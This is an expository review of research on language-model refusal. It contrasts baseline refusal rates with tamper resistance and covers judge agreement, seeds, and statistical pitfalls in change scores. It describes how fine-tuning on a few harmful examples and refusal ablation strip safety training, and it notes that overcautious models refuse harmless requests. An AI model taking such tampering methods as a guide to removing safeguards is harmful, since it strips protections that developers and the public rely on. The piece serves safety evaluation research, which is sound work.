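# Baseline Refusal and Resistance to Tampering as Separate Properties of Language Models

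## Two different questions about a model's refusals

Companies that release large language models usually train them to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud, malware and other harms. One can ask whether a model refuses such requests, and how much work it takes to make it stop refusing. A tester answers the first question by giving the model a few hundred harmful requests and counting the refusals. To answer the second, the tester has to change the model, by training it further or editing its internals, and then count again. This takes more work than the first test, so it matters whether the first count helps predict the effect of changing the model.

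The difference matters in practice. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, reports on nearly 2,500 answers that 27 models gave to requests for help with terrorism. The testers used no tricks and made no second attempts, and the models refused outright 57% of the time. Two of the 27 were copies of freely available models from which third parties had removed the safety training, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. According to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, held more than 6,500 such copies in July 2026.

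### How safeguards go in and come out

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an *open-weight* model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. A *closed* model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it only through a chat page or a programming interface. Its developer can add filters, watch for abuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that none of this holds for open weights, because users can switch the filters off and nobody can recall the copies. The only safeguards left are those the developer has built into the weights.

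Models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly through *refusal training*. The developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing. This generally happens late in training, after the model has learned most of what it knows from a huge body of text. The model keeps that knowledge but learns to withhold it. *Unlearning* is further training that is meant to remove the knowledge itself, such as the biology of dangerous pathogens.

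Both kinds of safeguard can be undone. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on new examples, and is the usual way to adapt a model to a particular job. It can be harmful or benign, depending on the examples. *Refusal ablation*, which hobbyists call "abliteration", suppresses the internal signal associated with refusing, without ordinary training. It can be applied to the weights or to the activations, which are the intermediate values a model computes as it runs. *Relearning* is the return of unlearned knowledge after further training.

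*Tampering* is the general word for changes that weaken a safeguard, whether or not anyone intends harm. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, include both accidental and malicious tampering. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clear accidental case, in which a small Llama model was fine-tuned on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors to make a clinical assistant. Its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its score on medical examination questions barely changed (52.5% before, 50.6% after).

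Closed models can also be tampered with if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private copy on them and serves it back. The customer changes the copy's weights without ever seeing them. This route is narrowing, as OpenAI will stop accepting new self-serve training jobs on January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base model, according to a company notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Cloud platforms still offered managed fine-tuning of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude in 2026, according to the software company Tessl.

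### The discovery of 2023

Early safety testing mostly kept the model fixed and varied the prompt. This was normal even for open-weight models. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta did not mention tampering in its published accounts of testing Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release.

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. They tested one open-weight model, Llama-2-7b-Chat, and one closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could change only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They wrote 330 harmful instructions covering eleven kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5.

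Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 1.8% of harmful requests and Llama-2 with 0.3%. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised these rates to 88.8% and 50.0%, and using a hundred examples raised them to 91.8% and 80.0%. The developers had used thousands or millions of examples to train the models to refuse, but undoing that training in GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on another set of ten examples, none of them overtly harmful, raised the rates about as much.

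Benign data had a milder effect, but in some ways a more awkward one, because a customer with no interest in harm could weaken a safeguard without noticing. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, a popular collection of everyday instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama-2 from 0.3% to 16.1%. (The starting rates differ between experiments because the models' standing instructions differed.)

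Two models are not enough to show that a lower starting rate leads to a lower final rate, even though Llama-2 started and ended lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo. They started only 1.5 points apart and were fine-tuned by different procedures. The experiment did establish that a near-perfect refusal rate describes a model in only one state, and that a cheap change can bring that rate close to zero. Judging whether a model is safe therefore requires asking both how often it refuses before tampering and how well its refusals withstand tampering.

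### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Refusal involves more than two distinct properties. *Baseline refusal* is the share of plainly worded harmful requests that the unmodified model refuses. *Jailbreak robustness* is how well the unmodified model keeps refusing when someone words the prompt to get around its refusals.

*Tamper resistance* is the effort needed to remove a safeguard while keeping the model useful. It is defined by effort because, as Casper and colleagues say, anyone can undo any safeguard with enough fine-tuning on enough data. They report that the best resistance outside testers have confirmed is several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning, where each step is one adjustment of the model's weights. Inventors of defences often report far more. Casper and colleagues also doubt that even thousands of steps would provide much protection, since running them may take minutes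 and cost tens of dollars.

The condition that the model stay useful matters just as much. Che and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods, and only TAR, which simulates tampering during training, resisted brief fine-tuning well. Against TAR, one attack in nine recovered more than ten percentage points of the removed knowledge. But the TAR models could hardly write fluent text, so an attacker would have gained little from them.

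Jailbreak robustness and tamper resistance do overlap. Che and colleagues ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on 65 models trained to unlearn biological knowledge. In 64 of them, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much of that knowledge as the best prompt attack, and the success of some milder forms of tampering roughly predicted which models were vulnerable to prompts. However, all 65 models descend from a single Llama model, and the researchers tested refusal on only nine models, too few to show a reliable correlation. A model that resists clever prompts has passed a harder test than baseline refusal, but a few steps of training may still break its refusals.

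The fourth quantity is the *harmful capability* that remains once refusal is gone. A model that agrees to every request poses little danger if it lacks the knowledge to help. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats a lower refusal rate as necessary for harmful capability but not sufficient. For example, when Hossain and colleagues tuned an attack on the model Qwen3-8B purely to maximise harmful-looking answers, the tampered model was willing to comply, but its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, dropped from 59% to 18%.

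OpenAI set out to measure remaining capability before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level for biological risk. This result is useful, but it does not measure how hard the refusals were to remove.

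Baseline refusal and tamper resistance, each taken as simply high or low, give four combinations.

| | Low tamper resistance | High tamper resistance |
|---|---|---|
| **High baseline refusal** | Refuses nearly everything as released. A few examples or a single edit removes the refusal and leaves the model about as able as before. Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 belong here. | Refuses nearly everything as released, and goes on refusing under a large attack budget, or gives way only when its general ability goes too. None of the 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested qualifies. |
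| **Low baseline refusal** | Answers many harmful requests as released, and tampering removes what refusal there is. Mistral-7B-Instruct is an example. | Answers most harmful requests as released, but has some narrow safeguard that is hard to shift, such as ignorance of a dangerous subject that the developer kept out of the training data. |

A refusal rate tells a reader which row a model is in. The question is whether it says anything about the column.

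Two of the cells need a comment. Hossain and colleagues use the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as answers become more fully and usefully harmful. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering and 0.90 after the worst attack. They caution that this reflects the model's weak initial safety and the level of harm it can reach, not only that it is easier to tamper with. A safeguard's resistance to tampering is hard to measure when the model had little safeguard to begin with. The top-right cell is empty, and the TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct comes closest to filling it. Its worst score was 0.12 below that of the undefended model, but its MMLU-Pro result had already fallen from about 0.45 to about 0.18 before any tampering.

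### Three candidate answers

The two properties may be independent. Refusal training rewards a model for its current responses, and ordinarily nothing in the procedure rewards it for responding the same way after someone has changed its weights. A developer could then raise the refusal rate as high as it liked without making the refusals any harder to remove. The figures in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) seem consistent with this. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of high-risk medical queries, while one medical fine-tune of it gave them to 61.2% and another to 4.8%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 20.7%, and its fine-tuned version reached 26.9%. The model that started safer ended up either much less safe or much safer than the other, depending on who had fine-tuned it and how. The comparison is limited because the fine-tuning differed, and the data alone can make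 a large difference. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that refusals wear away faster when the new examples resemble those used in safety training.

Benign fine-tuning can also make a model safer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with a high initial rate of harmful answers improved, two larger models ended about where they started, and a small Llama model got worse. However, a model that starts badly has more room to improve, so this is weaker evidence than it appears that baseline refusal and resistance to tampering are independent.

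The two properties may instead be linked through training. More and better safety training would raise both, and a high refusal rate would be a sign of thorough training. On this view, baseline refusal should predict resistance reasonably well across models, at least until the refusal rate gets close to 100% and can't rise much further. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) applied refusal ablation to models at different points in their safety training. Ablation removed the most refusal at about the point when the refusal rate first reached its maximum, and less as training continued. If the refusal rate stays near its maximum during that later training, resistance keeps rising while the rate barely changes. Training would then link the two properties, but when two models both refuse reliably, their refusal rates would still be a poor guide to which one is more resistant to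 tampering.

The remaining possibility is that current models hardly differ in resistance, which leaves almost nothing to predict. Hossain and colleagues searched for the most damaging version of each of nine attacks, excluding any that lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth. All 21 models ended above 0.74 on StrongREJECT, and the undefended models of seven to eight billion parameters all ended between 0.86 and 0.90. No measurement taken before the attacks could usefully rank models whose final scores are so close. If every model ends in roughly the same place, those that began safest will have fallen furthest. A researcher who records the size of the fall will then find that baseline refusal "predicts" fragility, but only because the fall is calculated from the starting score.

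How much models differ in resistance depends on the kind of tampering. *INSEP* (2026) compared several defences on one small Llama model. Under harmful fine-tuning, every defended model finished within 0.07 of the undefended one on a harm scale, which fits the idea that there are no differences to predict. Under the worst refusal ablation, the same defences spread over a range of 0.83. At least one scored well because it refused everything, including harmless requests, so the spread in useful resistance is probably smaller. Even so, models that are indistinguishable under fine-tuning may differ considerably under ablation, and baseline refusal could be of some use for predicting resistance to ablation even if it is useless for predicting resistance to fine-tuning.

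## Measuring refusal before the model is modified

A baseline refusal score depends on a fixed list of harmful requests, the settings under which the model answers them, and a *judge*, usually another model, that labels each answer as a refusal or not. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, sent 972 harmful requests to ten unmodified open-weight models before trying refusal ablation on them. Each model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, and the judge model WildGuard labelled the answers. Refusal rates ranged from 55.7% to 89.9%.

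A model's measured refusal rate depends a good deal on the list of requests used. The newer of Young's two Gemma models refused 5.7 percentage points less often than the older one on requests from four public test sets, but 27.0 points more often on requests for malicious code. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested 56 models on 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories. The models complied with roughly a tenth of the requests for harassment but with most of the requests for legal advice, so a list with many requests for legal advice will make almost any model look permissive.

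Compliance rates also depend on the test settings, so a poor score may only reflect a badly set up test. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 22% of the 440 requests when it had no system prompt, 11% when the system prompt told it to be helpful, and 9% when the prompt also mentioned safety. Llama-2-7B-Chat's compliance rose from 14% to 44% when the testers left out the formatting markers it expects around a user's message.

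Measuring refusal also requires defining it. Xie and colleagues count an answer as compliance if it gives substantial help, even if it opens with an apology or ends with a warning. They count everything else as a refusal, including gibberish and replies that agree to help but offer nothing useful, so a model can "refuse" because it did not understand the request.

### How well judges agree with people

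The oldest kind of judge is keyword matching, which counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a listed phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Young cites agreement with human labels of 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for language models fine-tuned as judges. These figures come from Xie and colleagues, six of whom labelled 7,040 answers by hand. They used 2,640 of the labels to train judges and the other 4,400 to test them.

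The unit is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would match if each assigned labels at random while keeping its own overall refusal rate. About 70% of the answers in this test were refusals. WildGuard agreed with people on about 81% of the answers, and chance agreement was about 51%, so kappa is 0.30 / 0.49, or 0.61. The correction matters most when nearly all the labels are the same. Xie and colleagues also tried Perspective API, Google's toxicity detector, as a judge. It labelled almost every answer a refusal, so it was right about 70% of the time, but its kappa was 0.01. The correction can also make high agreement look poor. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), human raters agreed on whether the text was coherent for 85.2% of answers,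 but kappa was only 0.24 because almost all of the text was coherent.

Kappa does not show whether a judge overcounts or undercounts refusals. In the table below, the first three columns of figures come from Xie and colleagues. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the refusal rate each judge would report for a model that refuses 70% of the time by human count.

| Judge | Kappa | Refusals it recognises | Compliant answers it recognises | Rate it reports when the true rate is 70% |
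|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.37 | 74.5% | 65.9% | 62% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.53 | 97.2% | 48.5% | 83% |
| WildGuard | 0.61 | 73.8% | 97.7% | 52% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.79 | 96.5% | 79.6% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 0.81 | 91.1% | 93.4% | 66% |

The same answers could thus give a model a refusal rate of 52% or 83%. Keyword matching gives a rate fairly close to the true one despite having the lowest kappa, because its two kinds of error partly cancel, though how much they cancel varies by model. Across 42 models that Young had edited, keyword matching on the opening of each answer and WildGuard on the whole answer gave average refusal rates half a percentage point apart, but their rates for individual models differed by an average of 7 points.

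The table overstates the advantage of the fine-tuned judges, which were trained on human labels for the same 440 requests. Half of the test answers were also to reworded, translated or encoded requests, and these answers are harder to judge than answers to the plain requests used for baseline refusal. The gaps between judges are smaller on other material. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.93 for WildGuard and 0.80 for phrase matching. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) used 200 answers from 32 models. Keyword matching reached a kappa of 0.54 there and missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly indirect ones. The fine-tuned judge from SORRY-Bench reached 0.80 on the same answers, about as high as the agreement between the two human labellers (0.81).

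A small sample labelled by people can be used to estimate how often a judge errs in each direction, and from that the true rate. Rodrigues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, uses such a sample to test whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit, allowing for uncertainty in the judge's estimated error rates. But these error rates may differ from model to model. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by as much as 0.24. Tampering can also change style. Young found that keyword matching and WildGuard agreed with a kappa of 0.73 on the unmodified models but only about 0.40 after ablation. Nobody checked the edited models' answers by hand, so it is unclear which method was wrong.

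### Refusing and being harmless

A model can comply with a harmful request without doing harm. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use on a relative at dinner. One made a dull remark about the economy, which Perspective API rated 0.04 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The other produced a string of abuse rated 0.90. The SORRY-Bench judge counted both as compliance.

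Judges also agree less about harm than about refusal. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) compared two judges on answers from Gemini and DeepSeek models. Their kappas on refusal were about 0.95 for both sets of answers, but their kappas on whether an answer was unsafe were 0.47 and 0.21. Swapping one judge for the other raised the overall unsafe rate from 6.4% to 17.4%. The swap had much less effect on the difference in unsafe rates between two kinds of prompt, which went from 11.5 to 9.9 percentage points. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), kappas among three safety judges ranged from 0.47 to 0.66.

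The distinction between "refused" and "safe" hardly matters for blatantly harmful requests. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compared WildGuard's "refused" label with the "safe" label of another judge, Llama Guard 3, on 200 answers to requests from AdvBench, an older set of openly harmful instructions. The labels matched in 93% of cases. They diverge when requests are ambiguous or when the model has changed.

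*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* has examples of the second kind. The researchers fine-tuned four models on everyday instructions and measured compliance with the SORRY-Bench judge and harmfulness with Llama Guard 3. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, since some answers helped without being unsafe. For the smallest model, harmfulness often fell with more training while compliance rose. Other models, fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions, began answering harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these letters unsafe, although they are useless to anyone planning harm and would count as refusals under the SORRY-Bench definition.

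The choice of measure can change which defence looks best. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama-2-7B with three defences against harmful fine-tuning, then fine-tuned each version on harmful examples. Before this fine-tuning, all three refused every test request. Afterwards, Booster-Only refused most often, 50% of the time, against 20% for VaccineBooster. But OpenAI's moderation tool rated VaccineBooster's answers safest, at 0.315 against 0.401 (lower is safer). The evidence is thin, as there were only ten test requests and the difference in refusals was not statistically significant. When the researchers trained and attacked VaccineBooster again with the same settings, it refused 40% of the time instead of 20%.

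### Seeds and temperature

A language model usually picks each word partly at random. *Temperature* sets the amount of randomness, with 0 meaning little or none, and a *seed* is the number that starts the random process. Both can change whether a model refuses. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that outcomes flipped between refusal and compliance at a rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Classifying each request by a single answer gave the wrong result for 7.6% of requests.

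An unmodified model's overall refusal rate is steadier than its individual answers, because changes from refusal to compliance tend to cancel out changes in the other direction. Xie and colleagues ran their test three times on 26 open-weight models and found little variation. Switching six models from temperature 0.7 to 0 changed compliance by 1 to 5 points.

Fine-tuned models are less consistent. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless sets of instructions, repeating each run with five seeds, and scored the results on the 440 SORRY-Bench requests. When they tested the same model five times at temperature 0.7, its scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. Training with different seeds added to the variation. In the most extreme case, copies of the Llama model trained on the same data for the same time complied with anywhere from 73% to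 82% of the requests. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the Llama models' average compliance but had no visible effect on the Mistral models. The Llama ranges at the two temperatures overlapped, so a researcher who fine-tuned only one Llama model could have reached the opposite conclusion about temperature.

The number of requests also limits how precisely a refusal rate can be measured. If a model refuses 70% of 440 requests, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points, assuming the requests are a random sample of those one might have asked. With ten requests and the same refusal rate, it is nearly 30 points. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judges can together make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly.

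### Refusing too much

As Fraser and colleagues point out, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score and is useless. A baseline should therefore also include the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The test set XSTest contains 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe requests for contrast. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones can tell them apart, but if it also refuses 60% of harmless requests, it is mostly reacting to alarming words.

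Young's results suggest that these needless refusals are linked to refusals of harmful requests. Ablation significantly reduced refusals of 350 harmless requests in 41 of the 42 edited models. A baseline score may therefore partly measure general caution, and an attacker who removes that caution also makes the model more useful for everyone.

The score also reflects what the developer chose to allow. GPT-4o complied with 30% of the SORRY-Bench requests and the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with 11%, although OpenAI had put more work into GPT-4o's safety. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's published rules, which permit more discussion of sex, politics and medical or legal matters. That decision does not imply that GPT-4o's remaining refusals are easier to remove.

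### Two limits on prediction

Researchers usually use a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, to summarize how well baseline scores predict post-tampering scores across several models. Even if the two properties are related, the observed correlation may be small for reasons unrelated to safety training.

One is restricted range. All three of Akram and colleagues' defended models refused 100% of requests before the attack, so no calculation could use that figure to predict which would refuse 20% afterwards and which 50%. The problem is common. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SORRY-Bench* page lists the benchmark as saturated, and 8 of the 31 models in its (sparse) sample had the same result on every item. The effect is large even when some variation remains. If the true correlation across all models is *r*, and the models under study have baseline scores that spread only a fraction *u* as widely, then,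 for a straight-line relationship with even scatter,

correlation in the narrower group = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

With *r* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.3, the result is 0.22. More ambiguous requests would restore some of the spread, but part of that spread would come from differences in what developers permit.

Noise in the measurements weakens the correlation further. The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variation between models that reflects real differences, with the rest due to seeds, judges and the choice of requests. If the errors in the two scores are independent,

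observed correlation = true correlation × √(baseline reliability × post-tampering reliability)

A true correlation of 0.6, with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, appears as 0.6 × √0.56, or about 0.45.

Noise in baseline scores matters more when the models' true refusal rates are close together. Suppose the errors in a baseline score have a standard deviation of 3 points. Among models whose true refusal rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the reliability is 400/409, or 0.98. Among models that all refuse nearly everything and whose true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, it is 0.5.

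Errors in the scores from before and after tampering are not always independent, though. If the same judge misreads one model's style both times, the shared error can raise the correlation. Most studies also cover few models. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.45 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.25 to 0.84, which is consistent with no relationship or a very strong one.

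## Measuring how hard safeguards are to remove

A resistance score has to compare a model before and after tampering, and researchers disagree about how to turn that comparison into a number. Some report how often the tampered model still refuses, some report how far its refusal rate fell, and some report how much work the tampering took. The choice affects whether baseline refusal seems to predict resistance, because several of these measures include the baseline in their formula and would correlate with it even if the two properties were unrelated.

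### Six measures

In the table below, *p*₀ is the share of harmful requests a model refuses before tampering, *p*₁ is the share it refuses afterwards, and *p*(*t*) is the share it refuses after *t* steps of a *T*-step attack. All six measures assume a fixed *attack budget*, meaning the limits the tester sets on the attacker's data, training steps, compute and search for good settings.

| Measure | Formula | Is the baseline in it? |
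|---|---|---|
| Post-tampering level | *p*₁ | No |
| Change in points | *p*₁ − *p*₀ | Yes |
| Change in log-odds | ln[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] | Yes |
| Refusal retention | requests refused both before and after ÷ requests refused before | Yes, as the divisor |
| Effort to failure | smallest *t* at which *p*(*t*) falls below a set threshold | Not in the formula, but the fall starts from it |
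| Area under the safety curve | average of *p*(*t*) from *t* = 0 to *T* | Yes, as the first point on the curve |

The odds of refusal are the number of refusals for each compliant answer, so a refusal rate of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a drop from 99% to 98% is a much larger change than a drop from 60% to 59%.

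Four invented models show how much depends on the measure. Assume that after tampering each model refuses only requests it also refused before.

| Model | Before | After | Change in points | Change in log-odds | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 19% | −76 | −4.39 | 20% |
| B | 60% | 18% | −42 | −1.92 | 30% |
| C | 99% | 79% | −20 | −3.27 | 80% |
| D | 60% | 35% | −25 | −1.02 | 58% |

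Model A has a slightly better refusal level than B after tampering, but B kept 30% of its original refusals and A only 20%. A is therefore slightly preferable for someone who has to deal with the tampered models, while B is preferable for someone comparing how well the original refusals held up. These percentages assume that the tampered models refuse only requests they also refused before tampering. If 6 of B's 18 remaining refusals (per 100 requests) were of requests it had originally answered, only 12 of its 60 original refusals would have survived, and its retention would be 20%, the same as A's.

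C lost fewer percentage points than D and retained more of its refusals, yet D lost much less in log-odds. Log-odds suit the comparison if tampering weakens a model's inclination to refuse by the same amount for every request, so that borderline requests flip first. In that case, tampering weakened C's inclination to refuse far more than D's, and the same weakening would have taken D from 60% to about 5%. Percentage points suit a count of the extra harmful requests a model answers after tampering. The refusal rates alone cannot show whether tampering weakens the inclination to refuse equally across requests.

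Log-odds are also sensitive to single answers when a model refuses nearly every request. If C had refused 98 of 100 requests at the start instead of 99, its fall would have been 2.57 instead of 3.27. A model that refuses every request has infinite log-odds, so the tester has to make an arbitrary correction before calculating the fall.

The same kind of disagreement occurs with real models. Young applied several kinds of refusal ablation to pairs of older and newer models and compared the losses in percentage points and in log-odds. In 3 of 21 comparisons, the model that lost more on one scale lost less on the other. In one of these, the refusal rate fell from 76.8% to 3.9% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 89.9% to 14.0% for Qwen3.8-27B. The newer model lost 3 percentage points more than the older one, but less in log-odds (4.0 against 4.4).

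The disagreement disappears when two models have similar refusal rates before ablation. OLMo-2-32B initially refused 83.2% of Young's requests, and Olmo-3.1-32B refused 84.1%. After one version of ablation, the rates were 3.6% for OLMo-2-32B and 65.0% for Olmo-3.1-32B. The newer model resisted ablation better by any measure that uses only the rates before and after.

### Why a change correlates with its own starting point

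Models with high baseline refusal will tend to show large drops after tampering, even if refusal after tampering is unrelated to refusal before it, because the change, *p*₁ − *p*₀, is calculated by subtracting the baseline. The size of this effect can be calculated.

Medical statisticians know this problem well. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, discuss it for patients recovering from strokes. If *r* is the correlation between the scores before and after, and *s*₀ and *s*₁ are their standard deviations across models, then

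correlation of baseline and change = (*r s*₁ − *s*₀) / √(*s*₀² + *s*₁² − 2*r s*₀*s*₁)

When *r* = 0 and the two standard deviations are equal, this equals −1/√2, or about −0.71. A researcher who expected zero would take this value as strong evidence that safer-looking models are more fragile.

The distortion grows when tampering brings every model to a similar level, as it nearly did for the undefended 7–8 billion parameter models that Hossain and colleagues tested. If baselines have a standard deviation of 20 points and post-tampering levels have one of 4, the correlation between baseline and change is −0.98 whether the correlation between baseline and post-tampering level (*r*) is 0 or 0.6. An *r* of 0.6 would mean that models that started safer usually ended safer, but the change score can't distinguish this from a baseline that predicts nothing.

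When all the models start close to 100% refusal, differences in how much they change come almost entirely from differences in their post-tampering levels. For example, if the standard deviation is 1 point before tampering and 20 points after, and the two levels are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), the change correlates with the baseline at only −0.05.

Dividing by the baseline instead of subtracting it does not solve the problem. Tu (2016), in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, considers before and after scores that are independent and have the same mean and standard deviation. The percentage fall then correlates with the baseline at about 0.71, so retention, which is what remains after the fall, correlates with it at about −0.71. More generally, for independent scores the correlation between baseline and retention is roughly

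−*V*₀ / √(*V*₀² + *V*₁²)

where *V*₀ and *V*₁ are the standard deviations divided by the means. If models average 80% before tampering and 20% after, with a standard deviation of 10 points both times, the result is −0.24. Retention is therefore less misleading than a change in points in that case, but zero is still the wrong value to test against.

Testing a correlation against zero can reverse a conclusion. Tu re-examined data on surgery for 47 gum lesions, in which the percentage improvement had a correlation of 0.354 with initial depth. The expected correlation if depth made no difference was 0.63, so the deeper lesions had improved proportionally less. A test against zero instead finds a statistically significant positive correlation, which suggests that deeper lesions improved proportionally more.

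Errors in measuring the baseline add to the problem. A model with a lucky baseline score will seem to fall further, because the luck is unlikely to repeat. Suppose every model truly loses the same number of points, and true baselines and measurement errors both have a standard deviation of 3 points. The measured baseline and the measured change will still correlate at −0.5. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes how trials of blood pressure drugs made this mistake. Many reported that drugs worked better in patients with very high initial pressure, but the link disappeared under proper analysis.

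The simplest remedy is to relate the baseline to the post-tampering level and leave the change out. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, recommend this regression for comparing a treated group with an untreated one:

after = *a* + *b* × before + *c* × group

In a study of tampering, the groups could be defended and undefended models, and *c* would be the effect of the defence on models with equal baselines. The coefficient *b* is the difference in post-tampering refusal, in points, associated with each extra point of baseline refusal. If the researcher uses the change in refusal as the outcome instead, *c* stays the same and *b* falls by 1. A slope of −1 between baseline and change therefore means that the baseline gives no information about a model's refusal after tampering.

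An older method, which Goldsmith and colleagues attribute to Oldham, correlates the change with the average of the two scores. The result is zero whenever the scores are equally spread out before and after, so it avoids the spurious −0.71. It does not help much with refusal, because strong tampering pushes every model towards 0% and shrinks the spread. Oldham's method would then correctly show that models with higher initial scores fell further. Only the correlation between the scores before and after tampering can indicate whether a high initial score leaves a model any safer afterwards.

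The post-tampering refusal level also has a weakness, as the case of Mistral-7B-Instruct showed. Tampering seldom makes a model refuse more, so a model that starts at 20% will end at 20% or below even if tampering cannot change its refusals.

### Counting steps to failure

The effort needed to remove safeguards is the measure closest to what people usually mean by resistance. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) sets a threshold for acceptable harmfulness. A model has strong resistance if no amount of harmful training takes it past the threshold, and weak resistance if crossing it takes more training steps than the attacker can carry out. The paper suggests setting the threshold at the harmfulness of the ordinary safety-trained model before any attack. It also considers a laxer threshold, which a defended model meets if it ends up less harmful than an undefended one after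 the same attack, but does not count meeting it as a real defence.

The definition assumes that the model starts on the safe side of the threshold, so the measure again depends on the baseline. Suppose failure means refusing less than half of harmful requests, and that C and D both lose one percentage point every ten steps. C, starting at 99%, takes 490 steps to reach 50%, while D, starting at 60%, takes 100, and the difference comes entirely from their baselines. Counting steps to a common threshold therefore makes high-baseline models look more resistant, whereas a change score makes them look less so.

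The size of this head start depends on how refusal wears away. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, work it out for a toy model with a single parameter. Let ℓ₀ be the model's starting loss on harmful examples, which is high when the model is unlikely to produce them. Let ε be the loss at which it counts as having failed, and γ the size of the attacker's steps. Then

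steps to failure = log(ℓ₀/ε) / (−2 log(1 − γ)), rounded up

With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the attacker needs 7 steps from a starting loss of 0.2 and 10 from a starting loss of 0.4. Each further doubling of the starting loss adds only about three more steps, while doubling γ cuts the 10 steps to 5. A better baseline adds some resistance here, but less than the attacker can remove by changing one setting.

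The same researchers also show that two models can behave identically and still differ in the effort it takes to change them. They rescaled some of the weights of a model with 6.9 billion parameters in a way that, rounding aside, left its outputs exactly the same. They then fine-tuned both versions on questions from WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge. The original took 125 steps to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions, and the rescaled version took 225 (medians of three runs). A baseline score could not have predicted this difference, because the two versions gave the same answers before fine-tuning.

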